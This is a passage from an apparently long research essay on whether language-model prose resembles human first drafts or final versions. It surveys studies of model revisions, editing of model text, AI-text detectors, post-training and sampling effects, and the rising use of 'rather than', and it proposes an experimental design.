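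These measures need many texts. With 86 essays spread over dozens of clusters, many clusters would hold only one or two essays, and even two halves of the same collection would look different. The embedding is another weak point, because most embeddings mainly capture what a text is about, which revision often doesn't change.

### When models and authors revised the same essays

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, made this type of comparison using the first and second drafts in ArgRewrite. They had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku each revise all 86 first drafts, giving them the expert's comments that each draft's author had received. Each first draft therefore had four second drafts, one by its author and three by models.

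In a plot of the embeddings, the human writers' revisions were small and pointed in many directions, while the models' revisions were much larger, pointed the same way, and ended in a region with no human essays. When the prompt asked for a general revision, GPT-5 mini moved the essays furthest and Claude the least. Other measures showed a similar contrast.

| Measure, for general revisions | Authors | Models |
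|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon measure of change in word frequencies | Mostly 0.2 to 0.3 | Average of 0.476 for Claude, nearly three times the authors' level for GPT-5 mini |
| Pronouns | Typically under 5% change | 40–60% fewer |
| Adjectives | Typically under 5% change | 57–90% more |
| Words with positive associations | Typically under 5% change | 37–54% more |
| Words with negative associations | Typically under 5% change | 24–38% more |

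The introduction to the paper describes the last two changes as roughly a doubling, which overstates the measured increases.

The result for human authors affects the design of the test. If people's revisions point in many directions, they largely cancel out in the average, and the first and second drafts occupy nearly the same region of the plot. There is then no clear path from draft to final version on which to place a model. Measured with these embeddings, the model's texts would probably be about equally far from both collections. The embeddings would be unsuitable for detecting revision, even if the two drafts differed clearly in their errors or evidence.

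The plot uses principal component analysis to reduce embeddings with hundreds of dimensions to two. This method can hide a gap between groups but can't create one, so the empty region is real for these essays. However, the human essays are all first and second drafts by 86 people on one topic. The writers were imitating a newspaper opinion piece, but the plot contains no published ones. Some published pieces might lie where the models' revisions ended up, which would mean the models had moved the essays towards professional prose. Adding a few hundred published opinion pieces about self-driving cars would settle this.

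The instructions also made more difference than the paper's conclusion suggests. Abdulhai and colleagues say that the models changed the essays substantially even when the prompt asked for minimal edits. But the "minimal" prompt in their appendix doesn't ask for light editing. It tells the model to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count. The prompt that asked only for better grammar had a much smaller effect, so the models can evidently leave most of a text alone. Without the expert's comments, the grammar prompt moved the essays by 0.039 for Gemini and 0.051 for GPT-5 mini, compared with 0.347 and 0.240 for the "minimal" prompt.

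All of these figures come from models revising somebody else's draft, so they don't describe a model's own first attempt. A separate experiment in the paper comes closer to doing so. A hundred people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, 45 without a model and 55 with access to GPT-4o mini. About half of the second group had the model produce much of the text. Their essays formed a tight cluster apart from the human ones, with half as many pronouns, 33% more adjectives and 14% more nouns. The share that took no side was 69% higher. The participants chose how much to rely on the model, so some of the difference may come from the people themselves. Nobody wrote a second draft, so the experiment can't establish whether the model's unusual prose is closer to a draft or a final version.

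### Finished on the surface, unrevised in substance

A text can be free of grammatical errors and still need a great deal of work, as one of Claude's revisions of the ArgRewrite essays shows. The essay's author had argued that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". When prompted to revise the grammar, Claude changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion that America is not ready. The new sentence is grammatical, but its reason contradicts its conclusion, which an author would probably notice on rereading.

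If this pattern were general, model text's position would be near or above 1 for surface features and near 0 for content. The evidence on surface errors is fairly strong. *Who Wrote This?* used GPT-4o to mark grammatical errors in human-written news reports and amateur stories, and in similar texts by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. The human texts typically needed 10 to 30 corrections, while the models' texts needed 0 to 10, often close to none.

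Part of the difference might come from the marker, because a language model may leave other models' phrasing unchanged and "correct" human phrasing that isn't wrong. GECScore, the detection method the paper builds on this difference, has a program correct a text and then measures how much changed. It told human and machine texts apart almost as well when a smaller program trained for text editing replaced GPT-4o mini as the corrector. Real errors therefore seem to explain most of the difference, although the smaller program is also a language model and may have some of the same biases.

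The news reports needed fewer corrections than the stories but more than the models' texts. Published reports are finished texts, so on this feature the models' texts appear to be even further from drafts than final versions are, as in the invented profile. This comparison is loose because the paper did not label any human text by its stage of writing.

The best evidence on substance is the LAMP corpus, which Chakrabarty and colleagues built from 1,057 paragraphs that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B wrote in answer to their questions. The paragraphs averaged 205 words. Eighteen writers with training in creative writing then made 8,035 edits to improve them, or about one for every 27 words, and gave each edit one of seven labels. The labels came from a preliminary study in which eight writers had described the faults in their own words.

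| Label | What the writers objected to | Writers who raised it in the preliminary study |
|---|---|---|
| Cliché | Overused phrases and images | 8 of 8 |
| Unnecessary exposition | Repeating a point, or stating what the reader can infer | 8 of 8 |
| Awkward wording | Ill-fitting words, unclear pronouns, "seemed to amplify" for "amplified" | 8 of 8 |
| Lack of detail | General statements where a scene or a fact would help | 7 of 8 |
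| Purple prose | Ornate language that conveys little | 6 of 8 |
| Poor sentence structure | Run-on sentences and missing transitions | 4 of 8 |
| Inconsistent tense | Unintended shifts between past and present | 4 of 8 |

The last column shows how widely the writers recognised each fault, not how often it occurred. Still, the faults that grammar checkers look for, such as shifts of tense, were the least widely recognised. The writers also found clichés and ornate prose, although the models had been instructed to avoid both.

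One of the paragraphs describes a father and daughter who regularly eat at a Japanese restaurant. The model's version opened with the hum of conversation and the clinking of chopsticks. The writer who edited it cut this and explained that the two had been coming for two years, since the mother's death. A grammar checker would not have flagged the original opening. In Faigley and Witte's terms, the edit is a text-base change, perhaps a macrostructure one.

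The two papers fit the idea that model text is finished on the surface but unrevised in substance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears in both, so the contrast doesn't depend entirely on different models. But LAMP has no control group. The writers were paid to improve paragraphs and might have made seven or eight edits to any paragraph, including one from The New Yorker. Expert readers in a later comparison preferred the edited paragraphs to the originals, so the changes were mostly improvements, but we don't know whether a published paragraph or a human first draft would have needed fewer edits.

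The faults would also have to be the kind found in human drafts. People's first drafts repeat themselves and lack detail, but it is less clear that they are full of ornate metaphors, which may be a habit of models and not a sign of an early stage. A researcher could ask the same writers to edit unlabelled model answers, human first drafts and published paragraphs on the same questions. If the writers cut exposition and added detail about as often in the models' paragraphs as in the human drafts, and much less often in the published ones, the models' content would be draft-like. LAMP already has the published paragraphs behind the questions, so only the human drafts are missing.

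A cheaper method has a language model do the editing. In *From Model-centered to Human-Centered*, Ma, Qing and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 list the edits that would bring a machine-written text closer to a human reference text. When GPT-4 itself wrote the related-work sections of research papers, each section needed about 3.9 edits, of which 2.3 concerned how it described the earlier papers, 0.8 their order, and 0.8 the comparisons between them. Prompting GPT-4 to reason step by step slightly reduced the edits to order and comparisons but not those to descriptions.

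These numbers are weak evidence of unfinished content because GPT-4 was instructed to concentrate on coherence and logical flow, so surface edits had little chance to appear. Moving a text towards one particular published version also treats every difference in content as a fault, including choices that are equally good. The study is more useful for showing that a text's overlap with the final version is a poor measure of how finished it is. Of the texts that human judges had compared, the preferred ones needed slightly fewer edits than the rejected ones (3.4 against 3.9) but shared slightly fewer words with the published version.

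### Why detectors of machine text don't answer the question

Programs that detect machine-written text also compare whole texts with collections of human writing, and some examine grammar or predictability. A strong "machine" score doesn't show that a text is unlike a draft or unlike a final version, because developers test detectors on how well they distinguish human from machine writing, and usually count both an author's rough notes and the published article as human.

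Results on edited text depend heavily on how the text is labelled. In *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a detector on four kinds of text: human writing, human drafts edited by an AI system, direct AI output, and AI drafts that a person, a model or another tool had reworked to sound human. Their detector uses a language model to compute the probability of each token twice, once given all the preceding text and once given only the previous token. It then compares the gain from the longer context with the gain expected at that point under the model's own predictions.

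When the texts were grouped by who wrote the draft, the AUROC was 89.15%. This is the chance that a random text from the AI group scores higher than a random text from the human group, so guessing would give 50%. When the same scores were grouped by who last worded the texts, the AUROC was only 65.50%. The score therefore mostly reflects who wrote the draft, and much of that evidence survives revision.

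"Draft" here means the version of a text before somebody else edited it. Knowing that an AI system wrote that version doesn't tell us whether it reads like a person's first attempt or like a published article. The pattern also isn't typical of detectors, since five of the seven others that Tang and colleagues tried were better at identifying who had last worded a text than who had written the draft. Plain log-likelihood reached 74.19% on who had last worded the text and 52.12% on who had written the draft, which is close to guessing.

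Whether generated texts score as more or less predictable than human ones also depends on the model that wrote them. On another collection, log-likelihood under the model Falcon-7B nearly always ranked texts by GPT-OSS-20B as less predictable than human ones, with an AUROC of 2.84%. Texts by the larger GPT-OSS-120B usually ranked as more predictable than human ones, with an AUROC of 78.34%. Neither figure measures the stage of the writing.

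Traces of the first writer also remain after someone else revises a text. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues had 81 participants edit machine-written drafts for tasks in which personal style mattered. Editing brought the drafts closer to the participants' own style, but they were still closer to the style of machine text. A detector might still have flagged the edited texts, so a "machine" score doesn't show that a text is unrevised.

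Before using a detector in this test, a researcher would have to run it on human drafts and their final versions. If both groups get the same scores, the detector doesn't measure anything that revision changes, and the model's score is irrelevant. If the final versions score as slightly more machine-like than the drafts, the detector's score can be added to the profile as another feature. The model's texts will then probably have a position far above 1, because the detector is built to separate them from all human writing.

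## Separating the effects of training stage, sampling and prompt

If an assistant's essays are close to the final versions in every comparison, there are several possible explanations. The assistant's base model may have learned to write that way from published text, post-training may have added the polish, cautious sampling may have removed the slips, or the prompt may have called for a finished essay. One set of essays can't separate these explanations, so a researcher has to vary the training stage, the sampling settings and the prompt.

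### What an assistant's probabilities mean

A base model's probability for a phrase estimates how often the phrase follows the same opening in text like its training data. An assistant's probability also depends on what raters liked. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers. Preference training often follows, commonly direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the model learns from pairs of answers that people or AI systems compared.

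In the standard theory of preference training, an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$ that reflects the raters' choices, and a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. The ideal result is

$$p_{\text{post}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a draft $d$ and a final version $f$ written for the same prompt, $Z(x)$ cancels:

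$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{post}}(f \mid x)}{p_{\text{post}}(d \mid x)} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{start}}(f \mid x)}{p_{\text{start}}(d \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,f) - r(x,d)}{\beta}$$

In an invented example, the starting model gives the draft a log-probability 2 nats higher than the final version's, the final version's reward is 0.3 higher, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The reward difference adds 3 nats in favour of the final version, so the assistant gives the final version a log-probability 1 nat higher than the draft's, reversing the order the starting model learned from its training text. Real training only approximates this formula, and some developers leave out the penalty. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes one such case, the reinforcement learning stage of OLMo 3.

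Assistants also predict ordinary text less well than base models do. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) found that this was true even after the assistants were retrained to recover the skill, and that they concentrated their probability on a smaller set of texts. Those models are now old, but if newer assistants behave the same way, they may assign low probability to both a human draft and its final version, and the higher score may go to whichever is closer to the assistant's own style.

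Post-training also makes a model's writing more predictable to other models. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), stories by Zephyr had 24.9% lower per-token surprisal after SFT than before it when scored by the OLMo 2 base model, which is unrelated to Zephyr. The drop was 9.2% for OLMo 2's stories when scored by a Mistral base model. A test that treated low perplexity as a sign of finished prose would therefore rate both models' stories as closer to final versions after SFT.

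The training stage with the largest effect differs between models. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step, in stories by OLMo 2. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT reduced it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, SFT reduced it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%.

The effect of instruction tuning on style also varies. For Llama 3.1 8B, *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) counted 28 Markdown formatting features in ten essays by the base model and 5 in ten by the assistant version. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that informational genres changed little between a base and an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3.5, but fiction moved further towards one end of the stylistic scale. A result for one model and genre therefore can't be used to correct results for another.

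Asking an assistant which of two versions is the draft may miss a difference that the model represents internally. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) asked a similar question of six open base models and their post-trained versions: whether German texts came from a person or an AI system. Simple classifiers using the models' internal states separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers often did not. With the same prompt, the post-trained model's answers were less accurate than the base model's in 14 of 18 comparisons, and where checkpoints were available for each stage, the decline usually came with SFT. On a different task, judging whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" are true, post-training improved several models' answers.

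An assistant's wrong answer about drafts would therefore not prove that it can't tell them from final versions. Laubrock did not study drafts or the models' own writing, so the results apply only to asking a model for its judgment.

### Temperature can push in both directions

If $p(w)$ is the model's probability for the next token $w$, sampling at temperature $T$ uses

$$p_T(w) = \frac{p(w)^{1/T}}{\sum_v p(v)^{1/T}}$$

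Sampling at a temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures increase the lead of the most probable token. Suppose a model gives "than" a probability of 0.97 and the slip "then" 0.03. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "then" falls to about 0.001, which makes the model's spelling look proofread.

Lowering the sampling temperature can make wording more draft-like. If a stock word from the draft has a probability of 0.60 and the author's later replacement has 0.40, a temperature of 0.5 raises the draft word's share to 69%, and greedy sampling raises it to 100%. A lower temperature makes the more probable word even more probable, whether it comes from the draft or the revision, so researchers have to measure the effect separately for each kind of edit.

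Discarding improbable tokens has a more abrupt effect. With a cut-off at 92% of the total probability, the program never writes "then", no matter how many samples the researcher takes.

### Asking for a draft

No published test appears to compare rough drafts requested from a model with authors' real drafts. The survey *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025) found nine papers that used more than one type of prompt, but none focused on comparing the language each type produced.

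The prompt also matters. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), people identified machine-written texts with 87.6% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 72.5% when new prompts were written to correct the features that had given the texts away. Even small changes to a prompt can affect a comparison between models. When Laubrock moved the question in front of the text, the difference between base and post-trained models changed by an average of 0.30 on his sensitivity scale. The average effect of post-training was 0.43 on the same scale.

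The closest evidence on asking for rougher text comes from simulations of student essays. *SWIM* (2026) reports that Claude, when asked to write at a low level of proficiency, roughly matched real students' overall rate of grammatical errors, but mainly through wrong capitals and misspellings. Its sentences were also much simpler than the students'. Models that were prompted without special training wrote longer essays, with a median of 304 words compared with the students' 167. A model asked for a draft could fail in the same way, by adding typos to a finished text. However, early drafts differ from weak writing, since an expert's draft may have complex sentences and no misspellings.

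The wording of the request can reduce this risk. *Error-Supervised Synthetic Learner Writing for Automated Essay Scoring* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the model not to write a polished essay and then insert errors. A prompt for drafts could describe the situation, for example "a first version typed in one sitting, for a co-author to read". It shouldn't list typos, repetition or loose structure, because the researcher would then be measuring whether the model follows the list.

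### Twelve conditions

The basic design uses a base model and the assistant built from it, two temperatures (1.0 and 0.5), and three prompts, which ask for a rough draft, a published version, or neither. This gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 conditions. The models write on the same topics in every condition, and the researcher compares their texts with human drafts and final versions on those topics.

Base models often don't follow instructions, so the request should be part of a document that they can continue. The line above the title might read "Rough first draft, not yet revised" or "Published version", or the document might omit that line. Researchers can also show the base model examples. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used three examples, with and without their lists and bold type, because a model copies the formatting as well as the content. But examples don't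 suit the prompt that names no stage, since every example is either a draft or a finished text.

Both checkpoints need exactly the same prompt. In *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), the base model received plain text and the later stages received the prompt in their own chat format, so any difference between them could come from the format. Laubrock avoided this problem by giving the post-trained models both the plain prompt and the chat version, and treating only the plain-prompt comparison as a test of training.

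The following results for one feature are invented. They use a scale where 0 is the average for the human drafts and 1 is the average for the final versions.

| Model and temperature | Rough draft requested | No stage named | Published version requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Base, 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Assistant, 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Assistant, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

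When the prompt names no stage and the temperature is 1.0, the base model scores 0.3 and the assistant scores 0.9, so post-training accounts for most of the assistant's score. Lowering the temperature changes the base model's score by 0.2 but doesn't change the assistant's. A researcher who tested only the assistant at both temperatures would wrongly conclude that language models in general write like published authors and that temperature doesn't matter.

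Other results would lead to other conclusions.

| Pattern | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The base model at temperature 1.0, with no stage named, is already close to final versions | It learned finished prose from its training text |
| The base model is close to drafts and the assistant close to final versions, at both temperatures | Post-training added the polish |
| The base model is close to drafts at 1.0 and close to final versions at 0.5 | The sampling setting removes features of drafts |
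| Both models follow the request | They can write in either way, and the result with no stage named is only a default |
| Asking for a draft adds typos but leaves the structure unchanged | The model imitates the surface of a draft |
| The request changes nothing, although the measure separates human drafts from final versions | The model doesn't produce this feature of drafts on request |

The first pattern is strong evidence only if the base model was trained mainly on text written by people. Recent web pages contain a lot of prose written by AI assistants, so an older base model or one with searchable training data is a better choice.

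OLMo 3 allows a more detailed version of the design. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* used 13 of its 7-billion-parameter checkpoints: the base model, three successive stages of a reasoning model, three of a conversational assistant, and six models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The researchers also ran the reasoning models with the reasoning step left empty. This comparison is relevant because a reasoning model can write and correct a draft before it begins its answer. If its essays were close to final versions only with the reasoning step, the polish would come from that drafting and correction.

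Researchers can't apply the full design to current commercial models, because the developers don't usually release the base models. Some services also ignore the temperature setting or don't offer one.

### "Rather than" in first and latest versions

In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) applied several parts of this design to a single phrase, "rather than", which had annoyed them in papers they were reviewing. They found it 0.134 times per 1,000 words in 4,744 papers on language processing from 2019 and 0.993 times per 1,000 words in 1,821 papers from 2026, about seven times as often.

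They also compared the first and latest arXiv versions of 793 of the 2026 papers. The average rate rose from 0.921 to 0.988, a difference of 0.067 (95% interval 0.042 to 0.093), or about one extra use for every two papers. The rate rose in 333 papers, fell in 346 and stayed the same in 114, so the higher average comes from a group of papers whose authors added many uses. Most related constructions stayed level or became slightly rarer, but "X, not Y" rose from 0.188 to 0.202.

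Authors added the phrase in 1,156 passages and removed it in 576. They kept the clause before the phrase and cut the contrast in only 86 of the removals, so they seldom treated the phrase itself as a fault. Much of the increase probably came with new text. The papers grew by about 800 words on average, with about 1.7 extra uses per 1,000 extra words, nearly twice the rate in the first versions. Some authors probably had a model's help with the new passages, so the increase may not show how people revise unaided.

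### The same phrase in papers written by models

Zamaraeva and colleagues gave models the titles and abstracts of real papers and asked for a paper of about 6,400 words. GPT-4o reviewed each draft, and the model that wrote it then revised it. The table shows uses of "rather than" per 1,000 words. The GPT figures come from 200 papers in each group and the others from 45 or 46.

| Writer | 2019 sources, first draft | 2019 sources, revised | 2026 sources, first draft | 2026 sources, revised |
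|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 1.62 | 1.98 | 1.80 | 2.20 |
| GPT-6-sol | 1.98 | 1.84 | 2.24 | 1.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 1.08 | 1.19 | 1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 1.06 | 1.02 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 1.03 | 1.20 |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Tülu 3 8B, final model | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

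The human-written originals of the GPT papers had rates of 0.11 for 2019 and 1.06 for 2026. With the same instructions, GPT-4o used the phrase more than three times as often for the 2026 sources as for the 2019 ones. The newer abstracts may have contained the phrase more often or covered topics that call for it. Either way, the source material in a prompt can affect the result as much as the instructions do.

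These rates can't place a model between draft and final version because the human versions differ so little. With 0.921 as the draft value and 0.988 as the final value, the position formula puts GPT-6-sol's first drafts for the 2026 sources at about 20 and GPT-4o's at about −10. The rise from 2019 to 2026 is also 13 times the difference between versions, so the phrase is a better indicator of when a paper was written than of how often its author revised it. The rates do show that GPT-6-sol habitually uses the phrase more often than the average for either human version.

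The models also differed in how they changed their use of "rather than" when revising. GPT-5.6-sol and Opus 5.5 added uses, GPT-6-sol removed some, and Sonnet 5.5 hardly changed its rate. But GPT-6-sol also added "X, not Y", which rose from 1.42 to 1.94 per 1,000 words for the 2026 sources, so counting only "rather than" would give the false impression that the model had cut back on contrasts.

Counts also don't show changes in how the models use the phrase. Zamaraeva and colleagues use "disavowal" for cases where authors limit their own claim, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". Disavowals rose from 3 of 50 sampled uses in GPT-6-sol's first drafts to 13 of 50 in its revisions, and from 11% to 23% in samples from Sonnet and Opus. The models may have been responding to criticism in the reviews, although the study didn't test this.

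Two of the researchers also labelled uses as annoying or legitimate without knowing their source. In the human papers, they labelled 9.7% and 6.2% of uses annoying in first versions, and 8.5% and 5.0% in latest versions, which is no clear difference. For GPT-5.6-sol, they labelled 0 and 1 of 31 uses annoying in first drafts, but 12 and 7 of 36 in revisions. On this evidence, a model's revision after a review is a poor substitute for an author's revision.

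### Where the habit comes from

The Tülu 3 checkpoints in the table show no sign that preference training or later reinforcement learning adds the phrase. This is weak evidence, because the papers averaged under 1,700 words and only 3 to 13 first drafts in each group contained the phrase. The experiment also used only one sampling setting (a temperature of 0.8, keeping the most probable tokens up to a total probability of 92%). It had no base model, so it can't separate the effect of post-training as a whole from what the model had learned before.

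Raters do seem to prefer answers containing "rather than", though. Zamaraeva and colleagues examined four collections of answer pairs used in preference training, controlling for length because raters tend to choose longer answers. In the two collections rated by people, answers containing the phrase had 1.37 and 1.24 times the odds of being chosen. In the two rated by GPT models, the figures were 0.99 and 1.09. The 1.09 comes from Tülu 3's own preference data, yet the trained model didn't use the phrase more, so a slight preference among raters doesn't always carry over to the model.

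They then scored 424 sentences with four open reward models. All four gave the original sentence a higher score than a version without the "rather than" clause, by 0.83 to 2.46 points. Most of that difference came from the extra text, since the original scored only 0.26 to 1.13 points higher than a version with another clause of the same length in place of the contrast. Researchers could score drafts and final versions in the same way to estimate the reward term in the formula for preference training. If reward models scored final versions higher, an assistant's preference for them would be weak evidence about the text it had learned from.

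Finally, a collection of 256,000 answers by models from 2023 isolates the effect of the prompt, because its developers assigned the instructions at random. Compared with an instruction to be helpful, an instruction to be honest raised the odds of "rather than" by 15% and lowered the odds of "not only ... but" by 32%. An instruction to state a confidence level lowered the odds of "rather than" by 15%. These instructions affected phrasing without mentioning style, so a prompt that names a draft or a published version may also change features unrelated to revision.
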